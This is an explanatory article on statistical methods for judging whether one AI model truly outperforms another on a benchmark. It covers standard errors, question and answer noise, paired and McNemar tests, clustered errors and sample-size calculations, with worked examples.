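# Statistical methods for deciding whether one AI model outperforms another

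## What a benchmark score estimates and why it varies

A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare it with other models. They run each model on the questions and publish the percentage it answers correctly, and the developer with the highest score claims the "state of the art". Miller (2024) noted in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that researchers tend to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether chance could explain the lead.

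One model can outscore another without being better. The benchmark may happen to contain questions that suit the higher-scoring model, the model may have answered some questions correctly by luck, or its developer may have tried forty versions and published the best. Statistical methods estimate how large a lead these factors would produce on their own, so readers can judge whether the published lead is larger.

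Suppose models A and B answer the same benchmark of 1,000 questions, and each answer is marked right or wrong. A gets 700 right and B gets 680, so A scores 70% and B scores 68%. Does A's lead of 2 percentage points ("points" for short) show that A outperforms B?

### Two meanings of "A beats B"

That depends on whether the claim concerns only these 1,000 questions or all questions of this kind, with the 1,000 as a sample. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

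Suppose model A answers 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so A may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that A answers question i correctly. A's benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the 1,000 questions, and its generalized accuracy is the average over the whole population of questions. The observed 70% is an estimate of both.

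When a benchmark score is used to estimate benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by running the model again as many times as the budget allows. Estimating generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions, requires an inference from a sample, and rerunning the same questions cannot remove the uncertainty in that inference.

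*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, with the correct answers scattered at random, and each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The second model will therefore score higher on those 100 questions every time the test is run, but this is little evidence that it is better on questions of this kind in general. A model that can answer half of all such questions will typically score about 5 away from 50 on a sample of 100, so a lead of 2 could easily come from which questions were sampled.

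Statisticians differ on which accuracy an evaluator should care about. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed set as the right target whenever the benchmark itself is of interest, and counts comparing two models on the same problems as such a case. Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely the right target, except where the questions matter in themselves, as in a driving-theory test with a published question list or a handful of famous open problems. They disagree less than this suggests, because Ye also takes the wider population as the target for broad questions, such as whether a training method narrows what a model can reason about. Most readers of a leaderboard conclude that model A is better at mathematics, which is a claim about generalized accuracy.

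Miller treats the questions in a language model benchmark as a sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. But people wrote the questions or collected them from somewhere, rather than drawing them at random from that population. The score therefore supports conclusions, at best, about other questions that the same process might have produced.

### The standard error of a 70% score

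Suppose an evaluator could draw 1,000 fresh questions over and over, and score A once on each set. The scores would scatter around A's generalized accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter (formally, the standard deviation of the scores across repetitions). For answers that are right or wrong, a single set of questions is enough to estimate it:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

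where s is the observed score and n the number of questions. For A, s(1 − s) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00021, whose square root is 0.01449, or about 1.4 points. Because of the square root, precision is expensive: halving the standard error to 0.7 points takes 4,000 questions.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true generalized accuracy, but any particular interval either contains it or does not. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people make fewer mistakes when they see intervals than when they see only significance tests, but a high proportion still overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

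The formula holds only if the questions are drawn independently. Ten questions about one passage, for example, carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The formula also leaves out errors in the answer key and in judges' grading, which can bias a score in one direction no matter how many questions there are.

### Question noise and answer noise

The 1.4 points mix two kinds of luck. Question noise comes from which questions ended up in the benchmark. Answer noise comes from the model answering the same question differently from one attempt to the next. (Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise.) The law of total variance says that they add up exactly, provided one adds variances, which are squared standard deviations:

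total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the question variance and the second the answer variance. For right-or-wrong answers the total always equals s(1 − s), where s now stands for the average of the pᵢ. The split can be anything. Here are three imaginary models that all average 70% on the benchmark of 1,000 questions:

| How the model reaches 70% | Question variance | Answer variance | Standard error, new questions each time | Standard error, same questions each time |
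|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Always right on 700, never on 300 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Always right on 500, right half the time on 400, never on 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |

Distinguishing these models requires more than one answer per question. Extra answers also reduce some of the noise. With K answers per question, the answer variance falls to 1/K of its original value, while the question variance does not change. If the model in the bottom row answered every question ten times, its standard error on the same questions would drop from 1.0 to 0.3 points, but its standard error for new questions would drop only from 1.4 to 1.1.

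The resulting 10,000 answers are not equivalent to answers to 10,000 independent questions. Treating them as if they were makes the formula give 0.46 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and less than half the correct value for generalized accuracy. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on repeated runs of coding benchmarks, where the pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

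Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, does not reduce the total variance either. Miller works through a true-or-false benchmark on which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1 and the answer variance disappears. But the question variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, where answer noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

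### How large the two noises are

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured answer noise by running twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools) ten times each. They used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to fix reported faults in real software. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. In one combination, the model Qwen3-32B with the scaffold R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If every task had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been 1.9 points. Comparing the squares of these two figures suggests that answer variance made up roughly half of the total variance, although ten runs give only a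 rough estimate of a standard deviation. At temperature zero, the same model and scaffold still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small differences.

A model's pass rate can stay the same between runs even when many individual outcomes change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, two runs of GPT-5 mini on 278 tasks both had a pass rate of 52.5%, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, half of them from fail to pass. Two runs are enough to estimate the answer variance. If the model passes task i with probability pᵢ, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Half the disagreement rate, about 0.087, therefore estimates the answer variance, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The total variance at a pass rate of 52.5% is 0.249, so the answer variance is about a third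 of the total.

Some recent agents are far more consistent from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks, and 48 of the tasks received the same score every time. Another run on those tasks would probably give a similar average. But as an estimate of the pass rate on similar tasks, the average of 87.2% still has a standard error of 4.7 points, because the sample has only 50 tasks.

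The choice of questions often adds more noise to a single model's score than the sampling of answers does. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) separated the two sources for four models on multilingual question answering, and the choice of questions contributed more for all four. For gemma2-9B, it contributed 0.95 points on a 100-point scale and the sampling of answers contributed 0.74, or 1.21 combined. Wang's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives similar proportions for SWE-bench Verified, where one model's score has a total standard error of 2.2 points, and 1.8 from the questions alone.

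For the difference between two models, the proportions reverse. On the same benchmark, the site puts the standard error of the difference at 1.9 points in total and only 0.22 from the questions. When the same questions are hard for both models, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty, but not the random variation in their answers, which is independent. A question component as small as 0.22 is to be expected for closely related models, such as successive checkpoints of one training run. Unrelated models would differ more in which questions are hard for them. But Wang reports the same pattern for different finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the question component was typically less than half the answer component. Repeated answers therefore improve the precision of a comparison much more than that of a single score.

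Separating the two parts of the variance with only a few answers per question requires a correction. The average of K answers still contains 1/K of the answer variance, which gets counted as variance between questions unless it is subtracted. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, skipping this subtraction left the estimated variances off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

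### P-values and the two kinds of error

A significance test of A's 2-point lead begins with a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same generalized accuracy. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Computing it requires the standard error of the difference. Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that when two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of their difference is usually close to that of a single score. (The rule breaks down on multiple-choice benchmarks when models do little better than guessing.) On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, that standard error is about 1.4 points, so A's lead is 1.38 standard errors. If the two models had the same generalized accuracy, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time, which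 is a p-value of 0.17.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which here would take a lead of about 2.8 points. This threshold limits false positives, in which the test declares a difference where none exists, to 5% of cases in which the null hypothesis is true. It does not limit false negatives, in which the test misses a real difference. Their rate depends on the size of the difference and the amount of noise. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

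Reducing noise can change the conclusion of a comparison even when the questions stay the same. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The gap between their scores was 1.7 standard errors (p-value about 0.09) with one answer per task, and 3.5 standard errors (p-value about 0.0005) after averaging over five successive checkpoints of each run.

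The p-value of 0.17 does not mean there is a 17% chance that the models are equal. This misreading is common enough that the American Statistical Association addressed it in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016). As the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Statistics organization speaks out on p values*, the statement's principles rule out reading a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, or as the probability that chance alone produced the data. For example, suppose a developer tests 100 changes to a model, of which 90 do nothing and 10 make a real difference. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 50%, the test will flag about 4.5 of the useless changes and 5 of the real ones. Nearly half of the significant results are then false positives, although every one of them has a p-value below 0.05.

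A large p-value is not evidence that the models are equal either. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so B might be slightly better, or A might be better by a margin that any customer would notice.

### Significance and importance

Statistical significance is evidence that a difference exists, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to matter. With 100,000 questions, a 0.3-point lead would be significant by the rule of thumb above, but few buyers would pay twice the price for a model with that lead.

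Wang gives an extreme example with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model has a 60% chance of being right on every attempt at every question and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, too large to detect the 1-point gap. With enough answers per question, this gap, or even a gap of a hundredth of a point, can reach any level of statistical significance. Yet if each model may answer many times and submit its most frequent answer, both score 100%.

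## Testing two models on the same questions

The p-value of 0.17 for A's 2-point lead came from a rule of thumb about how noisy such differences usually are. An evaluator who has both models' marks for every question can calculate the noise in this particular difference instead. The evaluator lines up the marks and counts how often the models agree:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
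| A right | 655 | 45 | 700 |
| A wrong | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Models A and B are both right or both wrong on 930 questions. On the other 70, called discordant questions, only A is right on 45 and only B is right on 25, which accounts for A's entire lead of 20 questions.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose first that A and B had answered separate random samples of 1,000 questions each. The variances of the two scores would then add up:

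unpaired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 1.45² + 1.48² ) = 2.07 points

A's lead of 2 points would be 0.97 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.33.

But A and B answered the same questions. Give each question a paired difference d, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. The average of d is A's lead, 0.02. With b for the questions that only A gets right and c for those that only B gets right, the variance of d is

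Var(d) = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.07 − 0.0004 = 0.0696

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.83 points. The lead is now 2.4 standard errors, the p-value is 0.017, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The data and the lead are unchanged. The unpaired calculation gave a larger standard error because it left out which questions each model got right, and so counted the shared difficulty of the questions as noise.

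How much pairing helps depends on the correlation r between the two models' marks:

Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2r × SD(A) × SD(B)

Here SD is the standard deviation of a model's marks across questions. In the example r is 0.84. The same scores of 70% and 68% lead to different verdicts at other correlations:

| Correlation | Discordant questions | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 428 | 2.07 points | 0.33 |
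| 0.3 | 300 | 1.73 points | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 214 | 1.46 points | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 129 | 1.13 points | 0.08 |
| 0.84 | 70 | 0.83 points | 0.02 |

The rule of thumb amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.5. With these scores, the lead becomes significant only above a correlation of about 0.76, which is high for unrelated models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the usual correlation between frontier models at 0.3 to 0.7, so A and B behave more like two versions of one model. Pairs this highly correlated do appear on leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.99.

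The two totals alone don't determine whether the difference is statistically significant. If B's 680 correct answers were all among A's 700, there would be only 20 discordant questions and the p-value would be below 0.00001. If the two models never failed on the same question, there would be 620 discordant questions and a p-value of 0.42. Developers often publish only the totals. Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the benchmark MMLU in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, but had to use an unpaired test because the per-question results were not public. Miller suggests that developers who do not want to release those results could instead report each model's standard error and the correlation between the models' per-question scores, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error.

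### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers there is an older route to the same verdict, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If A and B are equally accurate, a discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Seventy tosses should give about 35 heads. A got 45. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √70 = 2.39

The p-value is 0.017, as before. Before rounding, it differs slightly from the paired calculation because McNemar's test computes the variance as if the true lead were zero. The formula doesn't use the 930 questions on which the models agree, but they still affect the size of the lead, since 20 questions are 2 percentage points out of 1,000 but 20 points out of 100.

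Textbooks and software offer several versions of the test. The exact version replaces the normal approximation with the true coin-toss probabilities, and here gives p = 0.022. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before dividing, and gives 0.023. The mid-p version takes the exact p-value but counts only half the probability of the observed result, which brings it back to 0.017.

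The exact version of McNemar's test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. At the 0.05 threshold, the average rate was 2.0% for the exact version and 1.9% for the corrected version, so both miss more real differences than they need to. McNemar's original version exceeded 5% in some scenarios, reaching at most 5.4%, and the mid-p version never did. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact and corrected versions in any situation.

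Evaluators still use the two cautious versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies the corrected version, and Chandrahas's library applies the exact version below 25 discordant questions and the corrected version above. The loss of power is modest on benchmarks of ordinary size. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the cautious versions had about 3 points less power than the others.

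The choice between the original and exact tests affects the verdict only when the p-value is near the significance threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, the models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points. The original test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. The evidence is practically the same, so it would be a mistake to announce a winner just because the first p-value is below 0.05.

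### The paired permutation test

McNemar's test requires answers that are either right or wrong, but many benchmarks for AI agents give partial credit. The paired permutation test works with any scoring rule. If A and B were interchangeable, their marks on each question could be swapped, which would flip the sign of the paired difference, d. The evaluator therefore flips the sign of d for each question with probability 1/2 and recalculates the average lead. After several thousand rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the lead, in either direction, was at least as large as the observed lead.

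With five tasks, the test can be done by hand. Suppose A's score minus B's is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, for a total of 0.9. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the signs of these differences. Three give a total of 0.9 or more and three give −0.9 or less, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. Even if A had won all five tasks, the p-value would have been 2/32, or about 0.06, so this test cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level with only five tasks.

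On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, flipping the sign of a zero difference has no effect, so only the 70 discordant questions affect the result. Each round of the permutation test therefore amounts to 70 coin tosses, and with enough rounds the p-value approaches the 0.022 given by the exact version of McNemar's test.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

The difference between A and B is significant in the paired test, even though their 95% confidence intervals overlap over most of their length. A's interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8% and B's from 65.1% to 70.9%. Many readers judge a comparison by the error bars on a chart, and they might well call this result a tie.

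Even when two models answer separate samples of questions, checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is the wrong test of a difference. Two 95% intervals of equal width just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score, because the errors in the two scores are independent. Intervals that just touch therefore mean a lead of 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.006. If the p-value is between 0.006 and 0.05, the difference is significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap.

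Pairing widens the gap between the lead at which two models' error bars stop overlapping and the smaller lead that a test can detect. For models that score about as A and B do, the bars separate only at a lead of 5.7 points. An unpaired test can detect a lead of 4.1 points, and a paired test can detect one of 1.6 points if the models' scores are as correlated as those of A and B. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) lists reading overlapping bars by eye among the common practices in AI evaluation and remarks that it "does not answer the question". An interval for the difference between the two scores can be used to judge whether one model outperforms the other.

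Evaluators who judge two models by whether their confidence intervals overlap mostly err by missing real differences. When the models answer the same questions and their scores are positively correlated, correctly calculated intervals that do not overlap do indicate a significant difference.

### When questions come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that the 1,000 questions are independent. Suppose instead that they cover 100 passages of text, with ten questions on each. If A is better at reading contracts, it will tend to beat B on several questions about the same contract, so those wins are not independent evidence.

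Let m be the number of questions in a cluster and ρ the correlation between the paired differences of two questions in the same cluster. For clusters of equal size, the variance of the lead grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error grows by √1.9, or 1.38, from 0.83 to 1.15 points. A's lead is now 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.08 and an interval from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the lead is no longer significant. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice by looking at the results, but it means the 1,000 questions give only as much information as about 526 independent ones.

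In practice the evaluator does not need to estimate ρ. The clustered standard error comes straight from the paired differences:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

where d_ic is the paired difference on question i of cluster c and d̄ is the average lead. The evaluator subtracts the average lead from each paired difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and only then adds the clusters together. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel before the squaring, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If they share a sign, the cluster's total is large and squaring makes it larger. In the extreme case, where all ten questions about a passage always give the same paired difference, the benchmark is worth only 100 questions.

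Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for the scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

These standard errors are for single scores. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of the effect of a hard passage, so clustering can matter less for the difference. Kotawala measured the correlation of differences within clusters on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The median across nine pairs of neighbouring models was only 0.001.

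But subjects contain about 859 questions on average, and in clusters that large even a very small correlation can substantially increase the variance. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, with a McNemar p-value of 0.00006. Their within-subject correlation of 0.0067 multiplies the variance by 6.7, which reduces the lead from about 4 standard errors to 1.6.

That result is tentative, because there are only 14 clusters and the estimated correlation is rough. Anthropic recommends clustering by whatever unit was sampled as a whole, such as the passage in a reading test. Clustering by subject makes sense if the claim extends to subjects that MMLU-Pro does not cover. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, only the questions within them are a sample, and the adjustment is too large.

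### Averaging repeated answers

The noise that remains after pairing is often mostly answer noise. With K answers per question from each model, the variance of the lead is

( question variance of the difference + A's answer variance / K + B's answer variance / K ) / n

In the example of 1,000 questions, the three terms in the bracket add up to 0.0696 when K is 1. Suppose answer noise contributes 0.06 to that sum, a proportion consistent with what Wang found on MATH500. Five answers per question would then cut the standard error from 0.83 to 0.46 points, and no number of answers could bring it below 0.31. A's measured lead of 2 points would probably change too, since it also contains answer noise.

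Wang applies both methods to HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. For a model that scores around 50%, a lead must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging several answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The evaluator must average each model's marks on a question before taking the difference. Since those averages are fractions, McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error and the permutation test do. Some evaluators instead take a majority vote over the runs, so that each question is still marked right or wrong. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research questions that require both searching and calculating, uses a vote over three runs. On its 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's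 test gave p = 0.24. This test is valid, but it compares the models' accuracy under majority voting, which is not always how people use them.

### Miller's recommendations and what later work changed

Most of this was standard in medicine and the social sciences long before language models existed. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* collected it for AI developers. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score, using clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, reducing noise in the answers, comparing models by their paired differences, and checking in advance whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

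The paper illustrates the point with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins on HumanEval by 3.1 points and on MGSM by 2.7, while Galleon wins on MATH by 2.5. Galleon's lead on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, is the only one whose paired interval excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8 points), so choosing a model by counting wins would be misleading. MGSM repeats the same questions in several languages, and adjusting for this clustering reduces Dreadnought's lead there from about 2.7 standard errors to 1.6, which is too small for the interval to exclude zero.

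Miller suggested reducing answer noise by collecting repeated answers to each question or, for models that answer without reasoning first, by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Using probabilities removes answer noise entirely, but it is much less useful now that leading models reason at length before they answer, so repeated answers have become more important. Miller recommended repeated answers without data on how much they help, and Wang then measured this. Wang did not account for clustering, so his rule of thumb is too optimistic for benchmarks like DROP.

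Miller's intervals assume that averages over many questions follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a benchmark has only a few dozen questions. Arawjo simulated comparisons with fewer than 100 questions and recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers, along with an interval that adjusts the counts of questions that only one model answered correctly.

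Other researchers have looked for noise that the formulas omit. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Keller and colleagues fit a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, instead of relying on averages.

The advice to pair and to cluster still holds. The bigger problem is that few people follow it. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

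### Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 100 programming tasks, with each model attempting each task five times. Practising engineers wrote the tasks, which are set in large codebases, and incomplete solutions received partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%.

The researchers resampled the tasks and obtained a 95% interval of −1.4 to +9.7 points for the 3.6-point lead. Their permutation test gives p = 0.20 after Holm's correction for testing several pairs, so the results do not establish that the leading model is better.

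The paired formula gives nearly the same answer. The published intervals of ±4.7 and ±5.5 points correspond to standard errors of 2.4 and 2.8. If the samples were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 3.7 points. Because the two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.42, pairing lowers that standard error to 2.8. Pairing helps less here than in the worked example because the two models are good at different things. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41, and on 14 tasks their scores were at least 40 points apart.

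More runs would not help much either. Vrdoljak and colleagues also report intervals that reflect only the variation between runs, ±1.9 points for Opus and ±1.5 for Astra. These imply that even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error of the difference only to about 2.5 points, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. If only run-to-run variation is counted, the lead is nearly 3 standard errors, so Opus is probably better on these 100 tasks, although five runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. The results don't show whether it is better on tasks of this kind in general.

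Further down the ranking, a reader who took overlapping intervals to mean no difference would have missed a real difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3%, so their intervals overlap between 42.8% and 44.3%. But the paired interval for Fable's lead is entirely above zero, running from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The intervals also don't account for the researchers' choice of scoring rules, and one of those rules could affect the result as much as the noise. The team discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output length, which happened 27 times with Opus and never with Astra. Assuming the replacement runs scored as well as Opus usually does, counting the original 27 as zeros instead would have lowered Opus's score by about 3.6 points, its entire lead.

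## How many questions a comparison needs

If Claude Opus 5.5's true lead over GPT-6 Astra on tasks like those in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* is 3.6 points, an evaluator needs about 480 tasks, rather than 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Evaluators can calculate this number before running any model. It depends on the false-positive rate they accept, the power they want, the variance of the paired difference, and the size of the gap they want to detect.

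### Deriving the formula

Let δ be the true gap between two models and σ² the variance of their paired difference. With n independent questions, the measured lead scatters around δ with a standard error of σ/√n. At the 0.05 threshold, a test declares a difference when the lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The lead therefore clears the threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 standard errors above it:

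δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

Solving for n gives the required number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

For two models that disagree as often as A and B, with a paired variance of 0.0696, an evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.0696 / 0.0004 = 1,366 questions to detect a true gap of 2 points. With 1,000 questions the power is 67%, so one such comparison in three would miss the gap. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 5,500 questions, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which increases the number of questions by a third.

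Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of real models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, he drew the prescribed number of questions from the benchmark 1,000 times and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of draws, close to the intended 80%.

### The smallest detectable gap

Often the benchmark already exists and n is fixed. The first equation then gives the smallest gap that the test will detect 80% of the time. For right-or-wrong answers and small gaps, σ² is almost equal to the share of discordant questions, so

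smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √( share of discordant questions / n )

| Questions | 7% discordant | 13% discordant | 21% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 10.1 points | 12.8 points | 15.3 points |
| 500 | 3.3 points | 4.5 points | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |

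For models that score around 70%, the three right-hand columns correspond to correlations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the usual range for frontier models. A benchmark of 100 questions can't reliably separate two such models unless their scores differ by at least 10 points.

The empty cell marks a case where the formula breaks down. It would give 7.4 points, but a lead cannot exceed the share of discordant questions, here 7%. With only about seven discordant questions the normal approximation is useless, and the other figures for 100 questions are rough. (Tests for rare harms run into the same problem.)

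The number of questions a comparison needs depends on how often the two models disagree, so a benchmark has no single smallest detectable gap. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares techniques for answering questions about long videos. It treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions.

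A lead is significant at 1.96 standard errors, which is 70% of the smallest detectable gap. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test will give a significant result about half the time.

Some benchmark developers estimate the smallest detectable gap between models by experiment. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, reports that this gap falls from 30 points with 15 questions to 2 points with 1,500. But each of its tests compared the models on ten subsets of the stated size, so a single run on a benchmark of that size would detect only larger gaps.

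### Estimating the variance in advance

The evaluator has to estimate σ² before running the comparison. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests using the models' results on a separate validation set, or the pattern in earlier published comparisons. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark, the rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their rate of agreement on the test questions.

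Miller splits σ² into question variance and answer variance, so the formula can also be used to calculate how much repeated answers help. In one example, each model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, and there is no answer noise. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. This calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The assumptions give 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. Leaving out answer noise has a much larger effect, because the same comparison takes about 3,600 questions if each model answers each question once, at random according to those chances.

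Repeated answers can make up part of the difference. On a benchmark of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points under the corrected variance. (Miller's own figures are 13.2 and 7.5.)

Clustering raises the number of questions needed by the same factor as it raises the variance. On MMLU-Pro, the models ranked fourth and fifth are 6.6 points apart, and about 430 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap varies so much between subjects that, with subjects as clusters, Kotawala puts the requirement at 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. That figure assumes the extra questions come from new subjects, because more questions on the same 14 subjects would do little to show how the models compare on others.

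### A shortcut that halves the answer

Many power calculators ask for two accuracies and assume that each model answers separate questions. An evaluator with a paired design may be tempted to take the calculator's answer and multiply it by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the models' marks. Kotawala shows how this can go wrong for accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30. The paired variance is

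0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.327

and the required number is 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.05², or 1,028 before rounding. The shortcut gives 515.

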